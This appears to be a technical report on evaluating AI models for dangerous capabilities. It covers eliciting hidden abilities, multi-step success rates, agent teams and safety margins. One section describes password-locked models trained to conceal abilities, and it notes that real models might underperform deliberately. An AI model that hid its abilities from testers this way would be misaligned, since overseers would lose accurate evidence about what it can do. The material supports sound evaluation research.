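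A few demonstrations can supply those first successes. In Qu's experiment, training on 300 examples of combined operations raised one of the two stuck models from 0% to 75%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 99%. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% on two sets of string problems, even with twice the token budget. After a supervised warm-up, it reached about 50% on one set and 61% on the other.

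Cai and colleagues tried this on ordinary maths benchmarks with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used repeated sampling to find problems at or just past the limit of what each model could solve, and gave each model about 20 worked solutions from a teacher model in each of three rounds, followed by reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the original models. Reinforcement learning without the worked solutions lowered it by 0.5 points.

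So reinforcement learning can add ability, mostly by combining things the model can already do, but the model has to succeed at least occasionally for training to start. That settles much of the dispute for small models and tasks with automatic checks. It is still unclear how much a frontier model would gain on a dangerous task, where an automatic check may not exist.

### What this means for a test

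*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes behaviour a model can already reach more likely from training that expands what it can reach. It argues that neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning always falls into the same category. The distinction doesn't matter to an attacker who has the weights, but it should matter to a tester because it affects how well a sample of the model's answers can predict what training would achieve.

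When training mainly brings out abilities a model already has, testers can estimate how much more it could do without training it. They can run each task a few hundred times and treat any task the model solves even once as one an attacker could get it to solve routinely. When training adds new abilities, a model that fails several hundred times might still learn the task, so testers have to find out what it is missing. Qu suggests giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. If it usually finishes from step three but never from the start, it probably has most of the skills but can't combine them.

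| What testers find before training | What more training could do | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model solves the task in a few of several hundred attempts | Make success routine | Reinforcement learning, or fine-tuning on the model's own successes |
| It never solves the task but can do each step, or can finish a solution that someone has started | Produce a large gain, if something gets it to combine the steps | A small set of worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning |
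| It fails at some of the steps | Little, until it learns them | Training on those steps, with as much data as the relevant actor could collect |

Fine-tuning a model on its own successes is simpler than reinforcement learning, and in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment it brought faster gains at first. Those gains then levelled off, while reinforcement learning kept improving the model. A correct answer can contain useless or invalid steps, and fine-tuning on it teaches the model to repeat them along with the good ones.

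The gains from further training also depend on which version of the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pre-trained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. If a developer plans to publish its base model as well as the finished one, testers should probably try training from both, since an attacker could start from either.

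### Hiding an ability to see who finds it

A tester who has tried every row of the table still can't be sure that nothing is left, because nobody knows the true limit of a real model. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by training models to hide a known ability. Each model learned to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers then tried to recover the full ability without the password, using the model's score with the password as the measure of how much there was to find.

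They built these password-locked models for coding, maths, multiple-choice questions and finding errors in code, along with an artificial task. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a one-letter answer gives the model so little to learn from. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked other subjects too, even when each had its own password.

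Poor demonstrations were much less effective. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama but often far below its own ability, and more examples didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on fine-tuning with demonstrations from an earlier Claude. A developer testing its best model may have the same problem whenever no person or other model can demonstrate the task better than that model could do it.

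Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, and it recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in finding errors. It did worse in maths because the locked model was imitating a one-billion-parameter model that was very bad at maths, so it produced too few correct answers for the training to reward. The locked model still had the ability, because the researchers had put it there. A real model that doesn't improve under reinforcement learning may therefore still have the ability testers are looking for.

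Greenblatt and colleagues focused on fine-tuning. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting, and also used a lock that was harder to break. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions. On a coding task with the stronger lock, only fine-tuning recovered it. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access for it, but many outside evaluators lack that access.

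A test team can run the same exercise on itself. One group password-locks a copy of the model on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and another tries to recover the ability without the password. Suppose the locked model scores 10%, the same model with the password scores 70%, and the second group reaches 58%. That group has recovered 48 of the 60 hidden points, or 80%. An 80% recovery rate is a good reason not to rely on a real test result that falls just below a threshold.

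A high recovery rate is less informative, because planted abilities are probably easier to find than natural ones. The researchers had trained the locked models to be good at the task, so the ability was easy to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues found that, in very small models, locks that were part of training from the start took two to four times as much data to undo as locks added afterwards. A real model might also underperform deliberately, in ways that a password doesn't imitate. The exercise covers only what a prompt could have brought out, so it can't measure gains from new tools or from teaching the model new skills.

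### Other checks

Testers can try their procedure on a reference model, an older model whose best results are well known because many teams have worked on it. If the procedure gets 50% where others have reached 70%, the testers need to improve it before testing the new model. OpenAI's gpt-oss study used o3 as a different kind of reference. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a lower score from the fine-tuned gpt-oss model was evidence that it was below High too. That argument depends on the earlier judgement being right and on both models being equally well elicited. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 that did not refuse, so refusals could not lower its scores and make the comparison unfair.

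Having a second team repeat the elicitation is a more demanding check, as the CORE-Bench correction showed. The second team should have the same access as the first, including permission to fine-tune, and should not see the first team's setup until it has its own result. If it does much better, the first team had not fully elicited the model's capabilities. Matching scores are mildly reassuring, although two teams from the same company may have overlooked the same technique.

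The remaining check is to keep the original weights and score, wait several months, then rerun the test with the best methods published since. The new score can be much higher, even when the testers know their model well. OLMoE's developers raised the small open model's average score from 35 to 48 between two versions while leaving most of the pre-training unchanged, according to Interconnects. The rerun comes too late to inform the decision about the old model, but it shows how much the team's tests tend to underestimate its models. If its last three results were 8, 10 and 15 points too low, a margin of 5 points for the next one would be too small.

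## Combining parts: why a whole system can jump when its parts barely change

A safety margin based on past gains works if the next gain is about as large as the earlier ones. On a task with many steps, the next gain may be far larger. The chance of completing the whole task is the product of the chances of completing each step, so a small improvement in each step can turn near-certain failure into likely success.

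### The multiplication argument

Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The model finishes the task with probability:

p × p × … × p = p^n

On a 32-step task such as The Last Ones, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 3% of its attempts. At 97% per step it finishes about 38%, and at 99% about 73%.

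If the model stays at 90% but gets a reliable check of whether each step worked and is allowed one retry, a step fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. Success per step rises from 90% to 99%, so the same model finishes 73% of its attempts at the whole task instead of 3%. The retries add little computation, because the agent needs them on only one step in ten.

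The same addition is worth very different amounts to different models:

| Success per step | Whole task, no retry | Success per step with one retry | Whole task with one retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.001% | 91% | 5% |
| 80% | 0.08% | 96% | 27% |
| 90% | 3% | 99% | 73% |
| 97% | 38% | 99.91% | 97% |
| 99% | 73% | 99.99% | 99.7% |

The retry adds 5 points for the weakest model, about 70 for the one at 90%, and 27 for the strongest. This may partly explain why studies disagree about whether better models need scaffolds less. Goemans and colleagues expect that as models improve, basic additions will help less and complex systems will help more. In the table, a single addition does both, depending on where the model starts. A team that gained almost nothing from a retry loop on last year's model should therefore try it again on this year's model.

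The formula also gives the longest task a model can finish at a chosen success rate s:

number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

If a task requires every step to succeed and steps fail independently, a model that gets 90% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% per step, the length rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.9% to about 693. Once a model is reliable, halving its error rate roughly doubles the length of task it can complete at the same success rate.

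### Where the assumptions fail

The steps of a real task are not independent. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at the 32-step task and gets 90% of all the steps right. If its mistakes are scattered at random, about 3 attempts succeed. If they all fall in the same 10 attempts, 90 succeed. Whenever some attempts go better than others throughout, multiplying the average success rate per step gives too low an estimate for the whole task, so a safety test that relies on it will understate what the model can do.

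Checks also make mistakes. If the check in the retry example misses half of the model's errors, each step succeeds only 94.5% of the time, and the agent finishes 16% of its attempts instead of 73%. If it misses one error in ten, the agent finishes 54%. Even a perfect check is less useful if the model tends to repeat its mistake. If a retry works only half the time, the agent finishes 19% of its attempts with a perfect check.

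Some steps may be impossible for the model, and retrying won't help with those. If a task has 32 steps, and the model has a 99% chance of doing each of 31 steps but can never do the other, it never finishes. With a tool that always does that step, it finishes 73% of its attempts. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), a study of image generators, compares a combined ability to a logical AND, because it needs all of its component abilities at once. The study also found that the more components an ability had, the more suddenly it appeared.

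An average score can't show which of these situations a model is in. With 10 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps on The Last Ones. If all the steps were equally hard and each run ended at its first failed step, the agent would pass each step about 91% of the time and have a 5% chance of finishing. The same average could come from nine or ten easy steps followed by one that almost always stops the agent. To finish more often, the agent would need to be slightly more reliable at every step in the first case, but would need one specific skill or tool in the second. Testers can tell the cases apart by reporting where each run stopped.

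### What happens on long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how mistakes build up on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each model had a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, it looked up a given word and added its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of these, had less than a 50% chance of an error-free run by turn 15. If its accuracy had held steady at 99% per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69.

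The models became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. When they made every earlier answer correct, the largest models tested were still nearly perfect at turn 100. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this effect self-conditioning. It supports Barnes's guess that a confused record of past work leads an agent to make more mistakes, so a model may be least reliable when it needs to recover from one.

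Larger models were just as prone to self-conditioning. Asking models to check their own answers didn't fully fix it, and removing old turns from the record helped. Qwen3 models trained to reason in writing before answering did not have the problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

The researchers then put many words into a single turn and looked for the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors were equally likely at every step, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 9,750 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 1,940. A test of single steps would barely separate these two models, since both would score above 99.9%, even though GPT-5 could handle lists five times as long.

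Adding up numbers is much simpler than real agent work, where the model has to choose its actions and can often undo a mistake. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Their results are most useful as a warning against predicting performance on long tasks from short ones. For models that didn't reason in writing, multiplying first-turn accuracy by itself for each later turn would have greatly overestimated accuracy over many turns.

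### Are sudden abilities real?

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether AI abilities appear suddenly, and much of the argument is about what happens when the success rates of a task's parts are multiplied together. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, such as three-digit addition, until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply.

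Some elicitation techniques followed the same pattern. Asking a model to write out its reasoning beat an ordinary prompt only at around 100 billion parameters, and one kind of instruction training worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Those sizes are out of date, since much smaller models can now reason in writing, but a technique that fails on one generation of models can still work on the next.

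In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. A test of five-digit answers usually gives a mark only if all five digits are right. If the chance of getting each digit right climbs steadily from 50% to 90%, the score goes from 3% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits instead, GPT-3's sudden gains in arithmetic became smooth ones. With more test questions, even the small models scored slightly above chance.

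Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% of them appeared under just two scoring rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice rule that gives full marks or none. Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact match can hide gradual progress, but they considered this an incomplete explanation because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answers to get exactly right. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a multiple-choice score also jumps when the right option becomes the model's top choice.

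Later work suggests that scoring explains many of the jumps but not all. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that counting wrong digits is a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 2,724 instead of 9,724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two smoother measures, including the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Scores on both still improved abruptly once the model's error in predicting text during pre-training fell below a certain level.

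The most informative newer study, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), trained copies of small models on addition from hundreds of random starting points, then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, the copies split into a group that had learned the skill and a group that hadn't. As the models got bigger, the share of successful copies rose gradually. But a researcher who trained only one copy at each size, as developers usually do, could see a sudden jump. The two groups remained when the researchers used a smooth measure of performance. They also appeared in an experiment with 80 partly reset copies of a small pre-trained language model.

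So an individual model can make a real jump even when the chance of a jump changes smoothly. The experiments used small or partly reset models because training a frontier model hundreds of times would cost too much. The effect may be weaker in frontier models. If it occurs there, a developer can't rely on a smaller model from the same family to show whether the next large one will have a dangerous skill. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

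### Why harm can still come suddenly

Even if all-or-nothing scoring produced every jump in the emergence debate, many harms are all-or-nothing too. A software exploit that fails at the last step does not break into anything, and Claude Mythos Preview's chained exploits needed every link to work. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts", but the success rate on a task with many necessary steps is closer to the product of the success rates on each step, which can rise steeply while each step improves only a little.

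Testers therefore need to score both the whole task and each step. The whole-task score shows whether the model can do the harm now, and the step scores give earlier warning by showing how close it is. In the 32-step example, a model that finishes 3% of its attempts looks harmless, but it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and raising that rate by a few percentage points would make it dangerous.

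Other harms come in degrees. An intruder who gets stuck at step 20 may already have copied valuable files, and each fraudulent email can do damage by itself. Such harm rises more smoothly with ability, so a score for partial progress measures the danger better.

### Systems built by combination

Big Sleep combines a language model that can suspect a software flaw with tools that can confirm it. The model reads the code through a code browser, guesses what might be wrong, and uses a debugger to see what happens when the program runs. The debugger plays the same role as the check in the retry example, and checks in this field are unusually good.

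*From Naptime to Big Sleep* describes how a team used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find an unreported memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time to fix it before release (Willison, 2024). The team thought language models were well suited to finding variants of known flaws. Fuzzing, the standard automatic method, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash, but it was missing many of these variants. The team cautioned that a fuzzer made for the specific target would probably be at least as effective (quoted in Hasnain, *From Naptime to Big Sleep*).

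Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reports that Big Sleep went on to find twenty unknown flaws in open-source software, including the media programs FFmpeg and ImageMagick. Google Cloud says that the agent, combined with Google's intelligence about attackers, also found a critical SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about and were about to use. That would be a public example of asset gain, because outsiders don't have Google's intelligence. But it is hard to judge how much the agent contributed, because Google refused to give details, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*. The best measurement of this kind of combination is still the GPT-4 Turbo result from Project Naptime, Big Sleep's predecessor.

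AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for designing algorithms, relies even more on checking. It keeps a population of computer programs, each a possible solution to a problem. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, a language model changes some of the better programs, an evaluator scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats. The user usually supplies the evaluator. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes using a fast model to try many ideas and a stronger one to suggest better ones.

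On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on a 1969 method in this setting. Finding new matrix algorithms took 15 successive changes to the program. Suppose, for illustration, that each change had a 1% chance of appearing when needed. A model trying to make all 15 at once would succeed about once in 10^30 attempts. If the evaluator detects each improvement and the system keeps it, the system needs about 100 attempts per change, or 1,500 in total. This works only if each change improves the score by itself, so an evaluator that gives partial credit is very valuable.

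A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported uses well outside mathematics. It helped another AI model find workable solutions to an electricity-grid planning problem in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. In genetics, it reduced errors in detecting DNA variants by 30%. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, and it also reports good results for the cost with open-weight models. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from combining the parts, rather than from Google's models alone.

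AlphaEvolve works only on problems where a computer can score the answers. This limit matters in biology because a design tool's score is only a prediction, and someone still has to make the product and test it in a laboratory. Biological design tools are specialised AI models that predict or propose things such as protein structures, and they usually take some expertise to operate. Published risk assessments raise the concern that a language model could supply part of that expertise by running the tools for the user and explaining their results. The combination could help with design more than either part alone. But the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, including those in the laboratory, and few novices in Hong and colleagues' trial got through even harmless versions of the laboratory stages. Better advice from newer models could improve the chances at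 several stages at once, so assessors should test novices and experts with the language model and the design tools together.

### When more agents help, and when they hurt

Another way to combine parts is to have several agents share a task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools, prompts and total computation. There were four team designs. In the simplest, agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In the other three, a lead agent directed the work, the agents debated as equals, or the team combined both approaches.

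The table shows how the best and worst team designs changed the average score on each kind of task, relative to a single agent.

| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Workplace tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
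| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent. The financial tasks suited teams because agents could look into news, company filings and business operations at the same time, then combine what they found. In the Minecraft tasks, each action depends on the one before. A single agent crafted a wall by looking up the recipe and placing the materials. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which everyone could already see, and spent much of its budget on messages.

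Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents starts to hurt performance once a single agent scores above about 45%. Their results show that this threshold is only a rough guide. Single agents scored almost the same on financial analysis and command-line tasks, yet teams gained a lot on one and almost nothing on the other. Whether the work can be divided seems to matter more. The results for software and command-line tasks are less certain, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

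The researchers estimated that coordination failures multiplied errors 17.2 times when agents worked separately and 4.4 times when they had a lead agent. These figures are estimates of the extra work the failures caused. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent did. Still, the design with no checking did worst on at least four of the six tasks, as the multiplication argument would suggest.

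Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a mathematical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Let C be everything a single agent can see, M the messages that agents pass to each other, and Y the correct answer. Since the agents write M using only C, the messages can't contain more information about the answer than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

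Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that made perfect use of all the material it was given would therefore do at least as well as a team passing on summaries. Real agents use material imperfectly, especially when it is long or full of distractions, and a team can then do better by filtering it.

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require combining several facts, giving single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens. The single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest. With only 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, some teams did better.

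Comparing teams and single agents on equal budgets is the right way to find out whether teamwork itself helps, but an attacker can spend more on a team. The teams in Kim and colleagues' study used roughly 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for similar performance, which many attackers could afford if the team also worked faster or searched more widely. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in web development, the tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents and then rose, while the total kept growing. This is a limit on efficiency, not on what a larger group could achieve. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, involved hundreds of agents.

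### What tests of the parts can predict

Tests of individual steps can predict a fixed sequence fairly well, if testers measure each step from the situation the agent would actually be in when it got there. The chance of finishing is then:

P(step 1) × P(step 2 after step 1) × P(step 3 after steps 1 and 2) × …

This holds whether or not the steps are independent. Testers often start an agent partway through a task from a clean state they have prepared, which is cheaper but misses the effect of the agent's own earlier mistakes. Small measurement errors also grow over many steps. If success per step is 95%, give or take two points, the chance of completing 32 steps could range from 10% to 38%.

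When one step always stops the agent, testers can give it the result of that step and see how far it gets. If it then usually finishes the task, a single tool, expert or better model that handles that step could make the whole system dangerous. So the scores with hints on OpenAI's cyber ranges are a better guide to what a combination could do than the scores of zero without hints.

Testers can also predict the effect of a retry if they know how often the check is wrong and how often a second attempt repeats the first mistake. The gain from a search like AlphaEvolve's is harder to predict, because one improvement can make another possible. A good automatic evaluator makes a large gain likely, but testers have to run the search to find out how large.

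Teams of agents are even less predictable. Kim and colleagues built a statistical model from the task, the AI model and measurements of how the agents worked together. It picked the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, but explained only about 37% of the variation in scores. Such predictions can help choose which team to test, but they aren't accurate enough to replace the test. Dangerous work can also be divided among models that each passed safety tests, so testing each model separately doesn't show what they could do together.

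Testing parts separately is least reliable when a model has to learn to combine them during training. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) predicts that a model competent at individual skills will become similarly competent at pairs of them after a tenfold increase in scale, and at groups of four after another tenfold increase. But the models in *Select and Improve* had the separate skills and still failed to learn to combine them without examples.

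An internal part can mislead testers in the same way. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used the appearance of an internal component to predict when very small models would learn to continue repeated patterns, an ability that depends on that component. The forecasts were accurate in the original setting. Howe then changed the training data so that the component was useful for something else, and blocked the ability in ten runs. The component still appeared in every run, producing a false alarm each time.

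## Estimating the gains still to come

A test result applies to a model on the day of the test. The weights may stay the same for years, but scaffolds, training methods and prices keep changing. A developer that wants its result to hold until the next test needs a safety margin between that result and the capability threshold, to allow for gains nobody has found yet.

Suppose the threshold is 60% success on a set of dangerous tasks and the model scores 38%, a gap of 22 points. Sampling error could account for 5 of them. The test team has found gains of up to 15 points when rerunning old tests a year later, so the developer allows 15 for the coming year. That leaves 2 points to spare, and the model passes. Three months later, someone publishes a scaffold that raises the score to 47%. The model is still well below the threshold, but it has used up 9 of the 15 points allowed for the year. At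 that pace the remaining 6 would last two months, so the developer should retest or tighten its safeguards now.

A developer can also build the margin into the pass mark. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 rules, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts and treated the threshold as reached once the model passed half the tasks. A model could therefore reach the threshold with an average success rate of only 5%, by solving half the tasks one time in ten and the rest never. A low pass mark works well against techniques that make rare successes common, such as repeated attempts, but offers less protection against a new tool or training method that lets the model do tasks it previously could not do at all.

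### Measuring a gain in training compute

To set a margin from past gains, testers need a common unit, because five points on one benchmark may be a much bigger advance than five points on another. Davidson and colleagues use training compute. Their measure, compute-equivalent gain, takes four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new score.
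3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach the new score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step needs a curve of score against training compute. If the score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in compute, an enhancement that adds d points has a compute-equivalent gain of:

10^(d / b)

One example is a system that writes many solutions to a maths problem and uses a second model, the verifier, to pick one. With an ordinary verifier, the system scored 52%. A larger model trained with about 200 times as much compute scored 72%, so each tenfold increase in compute was worth about 8.7 points. Researchers then trained the verifier on human judgements of every reasoning step instead of only the final answer, which added about 8 points. That is roughly the gain expected from training the main model with eight times the compute (10^(8/8.7) ≈ 8).

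Davidson and colleagues often have too few results to fit a curve, so they can give only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

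The table gives some of their estimates.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on several benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
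| An agent that searches through possible programs | Over 10 on coding | None | About 80 times higher |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on maths | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Training the verifier on each reasoning step | About 8, on top of an ordinary verifier | 0.001% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's answers | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |

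Most of the surveyed enhancements had gains above 5 and some had gains above 20, usually for less than 1% of the cost of training. These figures come from older models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, and developers have since trained step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models. Today's test scores therefore already include those gains, and testers have to estimate the ones that come next.

### Why old multipliers make poor forecasts

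Davidson and colleagues took scores from published papers, usually one per enhancement, rather than running their own experiments. The inventors of a technique tend to report the benchmarks on which it does best. Some comparisons were also unfair. PaLM's developers had trained its largest version on too little data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful and step-by-step reasoning more useful. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with other models, the gain was smaller.

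The measure can also mislead when the data are good, because it depends on how much training compute helps with the task. If an enhancement adds 4 points and tenfold more compute would add 20, the gain is about 1.6. If tenfold more compute would add only 1 point, the same 4-point improvement counts as a gain of 10,000. This probably explains some of the strangest figures in the study. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers had an estimated gain of 5 on one maths benchmark and 1,700 on a harder one. Adding majority voting raised the second figure to 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues consider implausible.

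The measure is undefined for many agent tasks. A model cannot run commands without a scaffold, however much compute is used to train it, so no increase in training compute can match what the scaffold adds. This is a serious gap for safety assessors, because many of the dangerous tasks they care about require an agent.

Nobody knew whether compute-equivalent gains multiply when someone combines several enhancements. If they did, three fivefold gains would make a 125-fold gain. Davidson and colleagues suspected that they usually don't, since techniques for the same task tend to fix the same mistakes. Their best example is AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system for programming contests. Its developers added six improvements, one at a time, to a model with one billion parameters, and the share of problems it solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2%. Three of the additions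 slightly lowered the score, and two produced most of the improvement. The combined gain was a little over 6-fold.

AlphaCode is only one case, and additions can reinforce each other on a long task, as a retry and a reliable check do. The size of a margin depends heavily on how gains combine. Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute would raise a model's score on a dangerous task by 15 points. A future enhancement with a gain of 5, equivalent to five times the training compute, would add about 10 points. Two such enhancements would add about 10 points if they overlapped completely, but 21 if their gains multiplied.

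In a joint project by Qally's and SaferAI, Eli and Joel tried to turn these estimates into a forecast. SaferAI wanted it for assessing the risk of models whose weights are published or stolen. Eli and Joel extended the 2023 survey to estimate how fast enhancements improve over time, but they produced only very rough rates and acknowledged that many were based on guesswork. They concluded that the data were insufficient and that forecasters would need new experiments on how enhancements combine. They also wanted direct measurements on benchmarks related to dangerous capabilities, because a multiplier averaged over ordinary tasks may not apply to, say, planning a cyberattack.

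### The best score a training budget can reach

Instead of adding up single enhancements, a forecaster can look at the best results that anyone has achieved with a given amount of training compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones. For each model they recorded the compute that went into pre-training and the score after post-training on six benchmarks. They then fitted a curve that 98% of models should fall below. They chose 98% instead of the highest score because a few freak results would otherwise set the limit. The curve has an S shape:

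limit = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b log₁₀ C))

C is the pre-training compute, y₀ is the score at the bottom of the curve, L is the height of the rise, and a and b determine where the rise happens and how steep it is. For a budget of 10^24 arithmetic operations, the limit was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard maths problems and 42% on very difficult science questions.

To see how long such a limit lasts, the researchers sorted the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to each of the first three and checked it against the next. If the limit had not moved, about 2% of the newer models should have beaten it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of that. More models than expected beat the old limit in maths and, to a lesser extent, in following instructions. Among models released up to March 2026, the old limits again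 mostly held except in maths, where the limit rose mainly for models with a lot of training compute.

A second calculation held the number of parameters fixed instead of the compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, the limit in maths rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test that relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Part of both increases probably came from pre-training newer models of the same size on far more data, so the rise from 3% to 94% does not show how much somebody could improve an old model.

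These results suggest that the room for improvement differs by ability. Base models already score close to the limit on knowledge tests, so post-training has little left to add there, but they start well below it in maths and following instructions. An assessor can also compare a particular model's score with the limit for its training compute. If a model trained with 10^24 operations scores 40% on the hard maths problems, where the limit is 54%, methods already in use could probably add up to 14 points. The total gain still to come should be larger, because the limit in maths keeps rising.

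None of the six benchmarks measures a dangerous capability or a long agent task, so nobody knows whether the limits for those are stable. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a new kind of training could raise the limit at any budget. If too many new models beat the curve, that would be a sign of such a change, and forecasters should then refit the curve. Refitting is fairly cheap, because the researchers got almost the same curve for about 20% of the full evaluation cost by choosing the most informative models.

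### Forecasts that failed

AISI's trend for cyber tasks is one of the few forecasts of a dangerous capability that the public can check against later results. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Because AISI tracks new models under a fixed setup, the trend helps developers plan for a model's successors, but not for improvements to the same weights.

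A model a factor of four below a threshold is two doublings away from it. This revision cut the projected time until a successor reached the threshold from 16 months at the November rate to a little over 9 at the February rate.

The next models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, came in well above even the faster of the two trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a steeper trend. AISI had tested its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That check covers only models that already exist, so a developer that used the range as the uncertainty about the next model would have been badly wrong. By AISI's calculation, METR's software tasks gave a similar doubling time of about 4.2 months, so the fast pace was not specific to AISI's tests.

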